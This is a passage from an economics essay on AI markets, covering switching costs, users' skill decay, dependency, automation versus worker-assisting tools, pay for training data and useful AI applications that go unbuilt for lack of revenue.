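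Switching suppliers costs a large firm more. Suppose a company with 400 licences would have to spend $200,000 on retraining staff, checking security and rebuilding its systems. This would let its current supplier charge about $42 more per licence per month than an equally good rival if the cost were spread over a year, or about $14 more over a three-year contract. But large firms employ people to anticipate this, and they can demand a limit on renewal prices before signing or keep a second supplier ready.

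In mid-2025 the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed companies that build with language models. Only 11% had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from their existing supplier. Either lock-in or customer satisfaction could explain this. Menlo also estimated that OpenAI's share of business spending on models had halved since 2023, so any lock-in did not protect the market leader.

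Nobody appears to have measured how much switching costs raise AI companies' prices. OpenAI could help by publishing whether ChatGPT subscribers with more saved history were more likely to stay after it tightened usage limits in November 2026.

### When users lose the skill

An assistant also becomes harder to give up if its user gets worse at working without it. The invented figures below are for three translators who would each earn $4,000 a month if they had never used AI. The figures leave out the price of the assistant.

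| Translator | Earnings with AI | Earnings without it now | Most they would pay to keep it | Gain over never having started |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $4,400 | $4,000 | $400 | $400 |
| Ben | $4,400 | $3,700 | $700 | $400 |
| Carla | $4,100 | $3,300 | $800 | $100 |

Carla would pay the most for the assistant, although she has gained the least from it. She is right to renew at $200 a month, because without the assistant she would lose $800 in earnings. Yet she is $100 a month worse off than if she had never started using it. The company would see her renewals as proof that its product was working.

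Competition limits how much a company can earn from its users' loss of skill. Carla now needs an assistant to make up for the skill she lost, but any good one would do. A company that let its users' skills decay would therefore share the extra demand with its rivals. It would keep most of the gain only if it had few competitors, or if its users also faced a high switching cost.

Studies suggest that skills can decay when people rely on AI. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 procedures. Before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients. Three months afterwards, in examinations without AI, they found them in 22.4%. The study was not randomised, so a heavier workload or a different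 mix of patients examined without AI could explain part of the fall.

The best evidence on programmers is about skills they never gained. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, researchers working with Anthropic, gave 52 mostly junior programmers a coding task that used an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one, and did not finish the task significantly faster. Among those with the assistant, people who asked it to explain things tended to score well, while people who let it write the code tended to score badly.

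Several trials in education found learning gains instead. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), AI tools that instructors designed for their own classes raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations on assessments where students couldn't use AI, though the margin of error was wide (0.06 to 0.59). In *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a smaller intervention, software that chose each pupil's next coding problem, raised exam scores by 0.15 standard deviations. *StudentBench* (2026) found that AI and human tutors produced equivalent gains on the GRE, an American graduate admissions test.

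Test scores can misrepresent how AI affects learning. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) found that access to AI while studying raised test scores by 7.2 percentage points, but students with access were also more likely to break the rules on one test, so the gain may overstate what they learned. Comparing homework with exams can instead make AI look worse for learning than it is. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) warns that students may score far higher on AI-assisted assignments than on supervised exams simply because the two differ in format, stakes and timing.

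An earlier experiment suggests why AI help improves learning in some studies and harms it in others. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students one of two maths chatbots or no chatbot. An ordinary chatbot raised scores on practice problems by 48%, but when the researchers took it away, those students did 17% worse on an exam than students who had never had a chatbot. The second version gave hints, which teachers had helped prepare, instead of answers. It raised practice scores by 127% and largely removed the loss on the exam.

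The ordinary chatbot is easier to sell to a student with homework due than the version that gives hints. The hint-giving version also takes more effort to build, since teachers have to write the guidance, and a student who has learned the material may stop needing it. Companies therefore have a plausible reason to prefer tools that teach less, but none of these experiments tested whether students who learned less went on to spend more.

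### Telling dependency from reliance

In February 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported a problem with a trial of programmers' productivity. The trial required participants to do some tasks without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do unaided. Their reluctance could be a sign of dependency, but it could also just mean that AI is useful, since accountants would object just as strongly to working without spreadsheets.

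Economics has a way of separating the two. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of rational addiction treats past use as a stock that builds up and fades:

Stock next month = (1 − d) × stock this month + use this month

Here d is the share of the stock that fades each month. Use is habit-forming if a larger stock makes people want to use the product more. The habit is harmful if a larger stock also leaves them worse off at any given level of use, and beneficial if it leaves them better off. Carla's habit is harmful, because her past use has lowered her earnings both with and without AI. A student whose tutor makes each new topic easier and more interesting may have a beneficial habit, so wanting a product more after using it is not by itself evidence of harm.

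Becker and Murphy assumed that people foresee all this, which implies that even someone with a harmful habit judged it worthwhile when they started. That is a lot of foresight to expect from a 16-year-old choosing an AI companion, or from a doctor whose hospital has bought new software.

In an experiment published in 2022, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested whether past social media use creates demand for more among about 2,000 American smartphone users. They paid some participants to use social media less for three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day and was still 19 minutes lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped, as expected if past use creates demand. Other participants, who received a tool to limit their future use but no payment, cut their use by 22 minutes a day, which suggests that they had been using their phones more than they wanted. Allcott, Gentzkow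 and Song estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

Dependency is harmful when people would use a product less if they could decide in advance, or when it has left them worse off in a way they didn't expect. Ordinary reliance meets neither condition. Someone who relies on payroll software wouldn't want a tool to limit their use of it, and would choose it again knowing what they know now.

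Nobody has run an equivalent experiment on chatbots, but Kirk and colleagues ran a partial one. They tracked whether each participant came to like the model more and whether they became sadder when conversations ended. Liking and sadness both rose for 45% of people, as they might in a good friendship. For 23%, sadness rose while liking fell, which the researchers call a sign of dependency forming. For every 23 people who used a warmer model instead of a colder one, there was one additional case of this pattern. Four weeks of using a warmer model did not measurably improve people's emotional or social health.

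These changes in ratings over a month were small, and nobody diagnosed an addiction. Individual cases are harder to classify. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that his companion, which claimed to be autistic like him, helped his mental health and was worth the $40 he paid. He also said he wanted to leave the app but couldn't stay away.

How a company charges determines what it would lose by helping a user use its app less. Suppose self-control problems account for 31% of the user's messages, borrowing the social media figure for illustration. If the user gained full self-control, an app that charges a cent per message would lose 31 cents of every dollar they now spend. An app with a flat subscription would save the cost of those messages, and would lose money only if self-control led the user to cancel.

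## Does selling automation crowd out tools that help workers?

Employers spend far more on people than on software. In 2024 American employers paid about $15 trillion in wages and benefits, while the world spent roughly $1.1 trillion on software. A company that sells accounting software competes for part of a firm's software budget, but one that sells finished accounts can also compete for what the firm pays its accountants.

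In a 2024 essay, *Generative AI's Act o1*, Sonya Huang and Pat Grady of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital wrote that "Software companies turn labor into software", and that this opens up a market for services worth trillions of dollars. Mechanize, a start-up founded in 2025 to automate all work, called its market "absurdly large" because the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year. In March 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI had told investors it planned to sell AI agents for up to $20,000 a month, a price that makes sense only when compared with a salary.

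In customer service, a seller can charge much more for doing the work than for helping an employee do it. Intercom charges 99 cents for each query its chatbot resolves, and has also sold an assistant for human support staff at about $30 a month per person. Suppose an employee handles 600 queries a month. If the chatbot resolved them all instead, Intercom would collect $594, about twenty times the price of the assistant.

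The wage bill still overstates what AI companies can earn. Much paid work is physical, and competition should push the price of automated work well below the wage it replaces. Companies that sell tools to help workers can also earn from the wage bill. Suppose a tool makes 20 employees, each paid $50,000 a year, 25% more productive. An employer that wants more output gets the equivalent of five extra workers, who would otherwise cost $250,000 a year. An employer that doesn't can dismiss four people, keep output the same and save $200,000 a year. The tool's maker therefore only partly controls whether its product helps workers or replaces them.

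### What makes a tool pro-worker?

*Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson, 2026) defines pro-worker AI as AI that makes human skill and expertise more valuable. Expertise commands high pay only if it is needed and scarce. American air traffic controllers earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000, mainly because a controller needs years of training and a guard needs a few days. The paper sorts new technologies into five kinds by how they affect the scarcity of expertise.

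| Kind of technology | Example | Effect on the value of expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | An electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | Unclear |
| Capital-augmenting | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Unclear |
| Automating | A robot that installs cable | Falls |
| Expertise-levelling | A blood-oxygen sensor lets a technician do what once took a laboratory | Rises for newcomers, may fall for specialists |
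| New-task-creating | Fibre-optic networks that electricians must learn to install | Rises |

Tools that only speed people up may or may not help them, because extra output can lower prices. An electrician who installs 100 metres of cable a day at $2 a metre brings in $200. If a faster tool raises that to 200 metres but the price falls to 90 cents, the electrician brings in $180.

Acemoglu and his co-authors hold that only technology that creates new tasks is unambiguously pro-worker, because it creates demand for expertise that nobody has yet and so takes no one's job. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new jobs don't always pay well. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, where the work needed little expertise. The paper classes these jobs as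 closer to "more work" than to "new work", which makes its claim about new tasks nearly true by definition.

Its main illustration is the aircraft mechanic, an occupation with 161,000 American workers and median pay of $79,000. The paper imagines three AI tools:

- The Aviation Maintenance Automator watches through a camera on the worker's helmet and dictates each step, so that "any kid with a screwdriver" can do the job. Airlines would stop paying for training they no longer need.
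- The AMT Assistant (AMT stands for aviation maintenance technician) suggests tests, completes paperwork and helps a trained mechanic diagnose rare faults. It makes mechanics more capable, but it also lets novices compete with veterans.
- AMT Liftoff teaches mechanics to maintain spacecraft. Hardly anyone does this work yet, so the newcomers displace almost nobody.

An airline has a clear reason to buy the Automator. If it could hire untrained people at $45,000, it would save $34,000 a year on each job, and the seller could take part of that saving. The airline has much less reason to buy Liftoff, which would prepare its mechanics to leave for a rocket company. Liftoff is therefore the hardest of the three tools to sell to the employer, even though it most clearly helps workers. The mechanics would gain most from it, but they may not have the money to buy it themselves.

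### When replacing a worker pays but wastes money

Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere, and economists call the difference a rent. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that rents can lead a firm to automate even when doing so lowers overall productivity. In a hypothetical case, a worker produces goods worth 100, earns 60 and could earn 40 elsewhere, while an AI system would produce goods worth 95 at a cost of 50. Automating would raise the firm's profit from 40 to 45. But if the worker then produced goods worth 40 elsewhere, total output minus the cost of the AI would fall from 100 to 85.

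| | Keep the worker | Use the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Value produced | 100 | 95 |
| Cost to the firm | 60 | 50 |
| Firm's profit | 40 | 45 |
| Worker's rent | 20 | 0 |
| Total surplus | 60 | 45 |

The firm gains 5 and the worker loses 20. The mistake arises because the firm compares the AI system's cost of 50 with the worker's wage of 60, but employing the worker costs society only 40, the value of the worker's next-best job.

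The two sides could avoid the loss by agreeing on lower pay. At a wage of 54, the firm would make 46 and the worker would still earn 14 more than elsewhere. So the argument applies mainly where pay can't easily fall, perhaps because a union contract fixes it or because the firm pays well to keep people motivated. Acemoglu and his co-authors cite evidence that firms aim automation at tasks that pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere, and that this reduces workers' earnings. They add that managers in conflict with a union may automate to gain bargaining power, and would avoid tools that make its members more essential.

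Employers can also use AI to capture rents without replacing anyone. The paper describes how Teleperformance, a call-centre company, monitored staff in Colombia through cameras in their homes. The software logged people as idle if they stopped typing and sent managers screenshots of staff eating at their desks. A manager who can enforce effort this way has less need to win workers' goodwill through pay.

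If the AI system in the example cost 30 instead of 50, total surplus would rise to 65, and replacing the worker would make society richer even though the worker still lost 20. Customers also gain when competing firms adopt the same system and cut their prices. Ride-hailing apps made a taxi driver's knowledge of the streets less valuable, and drivers' earnings fell relative to the average. But the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 60% between 2000 and 2018, and passengers got a service they liked. Refusing such changes to protect incumbents would make an economy poorer, and Acemoglu and his co-authors do not propose doing so.

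### What would keep developers from building the better tool?

Developers build what they think customers want, and many believe customers want lower costs. Acemoglu and colleagues add that the leading AI companies have become good at selling automation to large firms, and that start-ups build on those companies' platforms and often sell to them. Tools that create new tasks may take years to develop, while automation is ready to sell. Johnson told MIT Sloan that replacing people is "the path of least resistance" for managers because it takes little imagination.

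Some of these obstacles should be temporary. The paper accepts that if pro-worker tools are more profitable, firms will eventually ask for them and somebody will supply them. The prestige that AI researchers attach to machines that match people may be a longer-lasting obstacle, and one that has little to do with revenue. The paper describes the field's highest goal as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

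The paper's own examples show that the market does produce some pro-worker tools. In 2024 a Chinese delivery platform added software that turns speech into text and text into speech, so that couriers with impaired hearing could phone customers. Their reviews caught up with those of other couriers, whom they went on to outperform. The platform benefited as well as the couriers. Another tool, Empowerment Companion, guides cleaners through their tasks and checks the results with a camera. According to the paper, it probably differs little, technically, from the app Amazon uses to monitor and dismiss delivery drivers. If so, whether a tool helps workers can depend more on the employer's intentions than on the developer's.

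It is hard to establish whether tools that help workers are getting too little investment. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson concede that no authoritative estimates exist, and they rely on anecdotal evidence that the industry favours automation. In the Brookings version of their abstract, they write that market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI. In the working-paper version (2026), they write that these failures "may lead to underinvestment", which is closer to what the evidence can support.

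### Do people delegate to AI or work with it?

The most detailed public data come from Anthropic's Economic Index, which classifies samples of real Claude use. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task with little input or only sends back corrections. It counts as augmentation if the user develops the work with Claude, has Claude check it, or uses Claude to learn.

Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic Economic Index report*, found that the share of conversations in which users simply handed over a task rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. The trend had turned by November 2025, when augmentation made up 52% of conversations in Claude's consumer app and automation 45% (Anthropic, 2026). Augmentation had risen slightly further by February (Anthropic, 2026).

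Firms that build Claude into their own software delegate more than consumers do. In September 2025 Anthropic classed 77% of this business use as automation. That share had dropped sharply by February 2026, so the data don't show a steady rise in automation. The consumer figures may understate people's willingness to delegate, though, because coding has been moving from the chat app to products designed for delegation.

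One of these is Claude Code, a tool that works through long tasks by itself. In the index's June edition, Anthropic (2026) compared blog posts written in each product. A typical post took 13 rounds of conversation in the chat and collaboration apps but a single prompt in Claude Code. Claude Code made more of the decisions for 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared, and an overall gap remained when both products used the same class of model. People who choose Claude Code may already prefer to delegate. But if the product itself encourages delegation, a company can shift the balance between automation and augmentation without retraining its model.

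Neither category, augmentation or automation, matches the economists' definition of pro-worker AI. A lawyer who discusses a contract with Claude for an hour is augmenting their work, but the firm may then need fewer lawyers. A shopkeeper who has Claude build an entire website is automating a task that no employee did before. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, those who delegated most were the most optimistic about their pay and job security, and 57% of all respondents felt that AI had made their skills more valuable. But frequent users of a product are likely to think well of it, and the survey didn't reach people who lost work to it.

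### Fewer hires, few layoffs

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reports on 66 interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. Neely (2026), in *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan*, says that two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, but only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. One company cut its planned hiring of document reviewers by more than 90%. Another decided it didn't need junior analysts because its executives could now query the databases themselves. Faisal (2026), in *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*, adds that contractors, especially those abroad, were affected first.

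Employers kept most of the benefit in Anthropic's study of companies using its AI. Among uses with a clear gain, 55% raised the company's output, 19% cut its costs and 7% directly benefited employees, according to Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录* (2026), a Chinese account of the study. Only 1% gave staff more rest. One executive found employees reluctant to reveal how much time AI saved them, because they wanted to spend the ten hours a week walking their dogs. Still, far more uses raised output than cut costs, which doesn't fit the idea that firms buy AI mainly to shrink the payroll. Anthropic chose the companies for variety and all of them were its customers, so the percentages don't describe the wider economy.

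Anthropic has gone further. *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, a study by its own staff (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), found that by August AI agents directed by employees logged six hours for every hour an employee worked. Since early 2025, the junior share of technical hires had fallen from 27% to 9%, according to Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026). The company had tripled in size over the same period. If technical hiring had also tripled, Anthropic would have hired as many juniors as before, and all the extra jobs would have gone to more experienced people. But about a third of its machine-learning managers reported hiring fewer people because of AI, according to Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*.

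The study also found something like new-task creation. Employees now build tools to monitor their AI agents, a job that barely existed two years earlier. In the economists' terms, AI at Anthropic may be making experienced people's judgement more valuable while automating the tasks beginners used to learn on. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026) reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study. A company about to sell its shares has an interest in showing how much work its product can do.

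Independent evidence is mixed and mostly older. In 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people used AI to automate tasks. The same year Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, using Danish records up to 2024, found that chatbots had had almost no effect on earnings or hours. Neither study can show crowding out, because employment records don't cover the tools that companies chose not to build.

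### Is AI better as a colleague than as a replacement?

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson expect AI to be more useful in collaboration than in automation. They argue that an automatic system has to be nearly flawless, whereas a doctor benefits from a stethoscope even though it is far from infallible. If that were true everywhere, companies selling tools that assist workers would outcompete those selling tools that replace them, and the market would correct any excess of automation on its own.

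Software development has become a hard case for this view. By late 2026, AI agents often finish programming tasks that require plenty of judgement and would take a skilled person a day or more. They still make mistakes, but they can save time without being nearly flawless if checking their work is quick. Suppose a task takes a programmer eight hours, an agent gets it right 80% of the time, and checking the result takes one hour. If the programmer redoes every failure, the average time per task is 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.6 hours, a saving of about two thirds. If checking took six hours, the average would be 7.6 hours and the agent would hardly be worth using.

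Checking work takes much longer in some jobs than in others. Programmers can run automated tests within minutes, but a school may need years to discover that a lesson plan failed. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even at Anthropic, non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. The economists' claim therefore looks wrong for much of programming but still plausible for teaching and nursing. They also doubted that AGI was close, and a firm that thinks it is close has a reason to skip pro-worker tools that it expects to become obsolete before they pay off.

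Forecasts for workers depend heavily on how far automation goes. In the modelling for Anthropic's *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, wages stay flat or rise if AI raises economic growth to as much as double its normal rate. If growth is faster than any in history, the modelling shows society becoming far richer, but wages and job prospects worsening for knowledge workers.

### Who gets paid for the training data?

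AI companies also use labour as a raw material, since models learn from records of what people do. OpenAI trains its models on conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans unless users opt out, and Anthropic adopted a similar rule for Claude in 2025. Both companies exclude business customers' data by default. A firm whose contract is worth millions can insist on this exclusion, while an individual has to find the opt-out setting. Users of free plans get a free service in exchange for their data, but subscribers who don't opt out supply data and also pay a monthly fee.

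Pay varies widely among the annotators who write or rate examples for models. Time magazine reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI, which paid their employer, Sama, $12.50 an hour. In 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to teach its models the work of junior bankers. Someone who worked 200 hours at that rate would earn $30,000 once, while the model could keep doing the work for years.

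Employees can supply the same kind of data while doing their ordinary jobs. Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied an AI assistant that helped customer-support staff and had learned from recorded chats, including what the best performers did differently. It raised productivity by 14% on average and by 34% for novices, but did little for the top performers, who got no extra pay for the examples they provided. In April 2026 Reuters reported that Meta was installing software on American employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, so that its models could learn how people use a computer.

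Such recordings can decide whether a firm replaces the people it records. In the rent example, suppose the AI system would produce only 88 without the worker's data. The firm would make a profit of 38 from it, less than the 40 it makes with the worker, so it would keep the worker. With the data, the system produces 95, the profit rises to 45, and the firm replaces the worker. A worker who could withhold the recordings could use them to bargain, but employers generally own what their staff produce at work. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson propose discouraging what they call expertise theft as one of nine policies.

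Anthropic's staffing study suggests that technology companies give their workers shares as another remedy. That could compensate engineers whose work trains their replacements, but it would not help the annotators in Kenya, because they worked for a contractor.

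## Which useful AI applications go unbuilt because they do not pay?

A tool that nobody builds has no sales figures or users, and usually leaves no public record. Suppose no company offers a chatbot that explains court summonses in Hausa. The reason might be that Hausa speakers can't pay enough for one, that models still handle legal Hausa badly, that people would rather ask a relative, or that the courts wouldn't share their forms. The sorting claim holds here only if the first explanation is right, and an outsider can't tell whether it is. Acemoglu's formula doesn't help either, because it compares technologies that both exist.

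To find what is missing, a researcher needs a list of what could have been built that doesn't depend on what was.

### The missing cancer trials

Cancer research has such a list because doctors group patients by organ and by how far the disease has spread, and each group is a possible target for treatment whether or not anyone is working on it. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2013), the study of patents and cancer that Acemoglu drew on, Budish, Roin and Williams counted the trials open to patients in 201 of these groups between 1973 and 2011.

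Proving that a drug extends life takes longest for patients who would have lived for years without it. Of two prostate cancer trials published in 2011, a company paid for the one on advanced disease, which took 3 years, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the one on early disease, which took 18. An 18-year trial could leave only two years of a 20-year patent.

| Patients | Five-year survival | Trials |
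|---|---|---|
| Cancer that has returned | Very low | Over 17,000 |
| Spread to distant organs | About 10% | Nearly 12,000 |
| Spread nearby | About 50% | About 10,000 |
| Not spread | About 70% | Just over 6,000 |
| No cancer yet (prevention) | – | About 500 |

Across the 201 groups, those with a survival rate ten percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials on average. This might be because treatments for early cancers are harder to improve, so Budish and colleagues looked at leukaemias and lymphomas. Regulators often accept blood measurements as evidence that a drug for these cancers works, which keeps trials short even when patients live a long time. These blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and among them, longer survival wasn't associated with fewer trials. If blood cancers were just easier to study, they should also have had more trials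 among patients with very poor survival, where blood measurements save little time, but they didn't.

That still doesn't prove that companies chose badly, since everyone prefers quick results, so the team compared publicly and privately funded trials. For each ten-point rise in survival, the number of publicly funded trials fell by 8.6% and the number of privately funded trials fell by about 13%. All six drugs that American regulators had approved to prevent cancer relied on publicly funded trials or on a substitute for survival data.

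Budish and colleagues then estimated what would have happened if survival from other cancers had improved as much as it did for blood cancers. Americans diagnosed in 2003 would have gained about 890,000 more years of life, roughly one year per patient. Valued at $100,000 each, those years are worth $89 billion, with an uncertainty range of $7 billion to $172 billion. The figure doesn't measure the companies' error, because it includes the benefit of finishing trials sooner, which a public funder would want too.

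Applied Clinical Trials' *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions* argues that the registry behind the study is a biased subset of a larger one. This matters most for the comparison of funders, since about half the trials didn't list a sponsor. *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* objects that companies mainly study breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer, and that patients with most of these live a long time. This objection is weaker because those cancers are common, which makes them large markets, and because Budish and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared stages of a single cancer.

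Like drug companies, AI companies may need a long time to prove that a product works, although they rarely have to wait for a regulator and patents matter less to them. A sales assistant can show results within a week, while a reading tutor may need a year or more of school tests. Such a long wait is awkward at a company like OpenAI, whose president has asked staff to plan most projects over about six months. A quick test that reliably predicted later reading ability might shorten the wait for tutors, as blood measurements did for leukaemia drugs. A test that predicted it poorly would repeat the problem with thumbs-up ratings.

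### Has AI research narrowed?

Nobody has a list of all possible AI products, so researchers have measured the breadth of published work instead. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2020) examined papers in a large public archive and found that the diversity of topics rose after 2012 but stagnated from 2017. Random samples of 1,000 papers with company involvement were less diverse on every measure than samples of the same size without it. Company researchers concentrated on deep learning, the method behind today's chatbots, and did less work on other methods, on ethics and on uses in health.

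Zhou, Pan and Ke (2026), in *The AI research space shapes country academic performance*, sorted 494,311 journal and conference papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. Papers became more evenly spread across topics until about 2012, then less evenly spread. Zhou and colleagues consider this later decline consistent with earlier evidence of narrowing, but it conflicts with the rise in diversity that Klinger and colleagues found between 2012 and 2017. The two teams used different collections of papers and different measures, and when the narrowing began remains uncertain.

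Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, give the latest figures, which cover five leading conferences. Papers about language models rose from fewer than 340 in 2022 to 3,720 in 2025, and from under 4% of all papers to 19%. But the conferences also grew, and the number of papers on other topics nearly doubled, from about 8,400 to about 16,100, even as their share fell. Even where a topic did not grow, as with machine translation, this may not be a loss, since general language models also translate.

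Companies may not have caused the shift. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) found that computer science papers grew more alike as the field concentrated on deep learning and generative AI, while physics and mathematics papers stayed as varied as before. This suggests a cause specific to computing, although health and life sciences papers also grew more alike, and faster after 2022. The simplest explanation for computing is that deep learning worked, so researchers with no interest in revenue would also have moved to it quickly.

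The questions that companies avoid are more revealing than the overall spread of research. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found that 49% of the published research it examined had ties to industry. Those ties were especially common in studies of people sharing misinformation and sparse in studies of how the platforms work. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how corporate AI safety research similarly favours testing models before release over studying problems, such as bias, that appear in use. Commercial interest is a more obvious explanation for both patterns than scientific promise. A narrower agenda needn't mean worse work, though. *Quantifying the Knowledge Proximity Between Academic and Industry Research* (2026) cites a finding that AI papers from industry teams are more likely to be disruptive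 and highly cited.

### Small languages and poor patients

Languages are a better test than research topics because, like cancers, they can be listed. In 2022 Damián Blasi, Antonios Anastasopoulos and Graham Neubig found that the economic weight of a language's speakers was a better predictor of how much research it received than the number of speakers. This fits the sorting claim, although rich countries also have more universities, which could also explain the result. *LLLMs* (2025), a survey of research on the limitations of language models, found that the share of that research on language and culture declined after mid-2023.

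Speakers of neglected languages can also pay more for the same service. Providers charge by the token, a fragment of text, and in 2023 Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in some languages as in others.

Companies have built tools for languages with few paying customers. In 2022 Meta released a free model that translates between 200 languages, and in 2024 Google added 110 languages to its free translation service. Thousands of languages still have almost none of these tools, but the evidence suggests that the larger neglected languages get them late and in a weaker form rather than never.

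A useful application can get built even if no AI laboratory set out to make it. Penda Health, a chain of low-cost clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, used one of OpenAI's general models to build a tool that checks clinicians' decisions during a visit. In a 2025 study of nearly 40,000 visits, Penda and OpenAI reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the tool. OpenAI had trained the model for customers everywhere, so Penda only had to adapt it. But most clinics for poor patients have neither the software staff nor the help from OpenAI that Penda had.

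### Work with no buyer

AI laboratories also do a lot of work that nobody pays for. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts that no customer had ordered, written by an unreleased model. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and that the manuscripts cover 372 families of results. Each result took about three hours of computing on average.

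The mathematics was also cheap. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which describes an earlier batch, puts the computing cost of finding all ten solutions at roughly $2,000. At the same $200 each, the 4,000 later problems would have cost $800,000, which OpenAI earns in under ten minutes at its November run rate. The real bill was probably higher, since this leaves out staff and training the model. Even so, the mathematics is weak evidence that OpenAI would give up much revenue for work it can't sell.

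OpenAI says it does the work because it tests models on open problems while developing them and because it wants scientists to have better tools. For the second reason, it has also offered 100,000 researchers free access to its best ChatGPT models. Both reasons could be sincere and still help OpenAI sell its models. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported the new results in the week OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the model that produced them. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) counts about 1.3 million people a week who use ChatGPT for advanced science and mathematics.

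Publishing results for free doesn't give other researchers free access to the tools that produced them. A panel of mathematicians advising OpenAI asked laboratories to stop testing hard problems on private models, saying this risked "creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field".

Klinger and colleagues list several reasons why technology companies publish research that rivals could use, including that publishing attracts talented staff and that a new method is worth most to whoever has the data and computers to exploit it. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, suggests that this openness has limits. In 2022 the company released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, free for anyone to use. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, came with limits on commercial use. By then DeepMind's sister company, Isomorphic Labs, had signed deals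 with two large drug makers. The earlier predictions stayed free, so the prospect of sales can't fully explain DeepMind's decisions, but it seems to have influenced what the company gave away next.

Counting prestige and recruitment as delayed revenue would make the sorting claim impossible to refute, because almost any project might impress somebody. Work done for prestige fills some of the gaps that revenue leaves, but there is no reason to expect it to fill the most harmful ones, because the most impressive projects are not necessarily those that would help people most. A proof of a famous conjecture makes headlines around the world, while a chatbot that explains court summonses in Hausa probably won't.

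### What falling costs can and can't fix

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a public library that can afford five cents per user per month could afford a service that now costs $1 to run after about 14 months. Serving a language that needs 15 times as many tokens as English would cost what English costs now after about a year.

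The rate varies a lot between tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one estimate of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. It cites another of 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on a different one. At 3.2-fold a year, the library would wait more than two and a half years.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make it harder for a company to keep a capability expensive. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card trailed the leading models by a year or less. A charity can adapt one of these models for its users even if no AI lab is interested in serving them.

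If every capability becomes nearly free within a year or two, lack of revenue will delay most uses but not prevent them. This is probably the best argument against the strongest version of the sorting claim.

However, computing is often a small part of the cost. A tutoring programme might spend $1 per pupil on computing and $4 on phones, teacher training and checking that pupils learn. A 13-fold fall in the price of computing would reduce the total from $5 to $4.08, and the programme would still need funding for the other $4.

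The cost of training leading models is also rising, an estimated 3.5-fold a year (Epoch AI, 2026), so laboratories have good reason to offer each advance first to customers who can pay for it. Lower prices help poor users but reduce what companies earn from each answer. *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) treats cheaper tokens as a threat to the case for investing in AI.

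### How to find out

A study could settle much of this by making its own list and then changing who gets paid.

1. An independent panel lists several hundred possible uses of AI, such as a reading tutor in each of 40 languages. It estimates how much each would help people and how much users could pay.
2. Engineers spend two weeks building a private prototype of each use, and a sample of the intended users tries it. The panel drops any use that fails technically or that people don't want.
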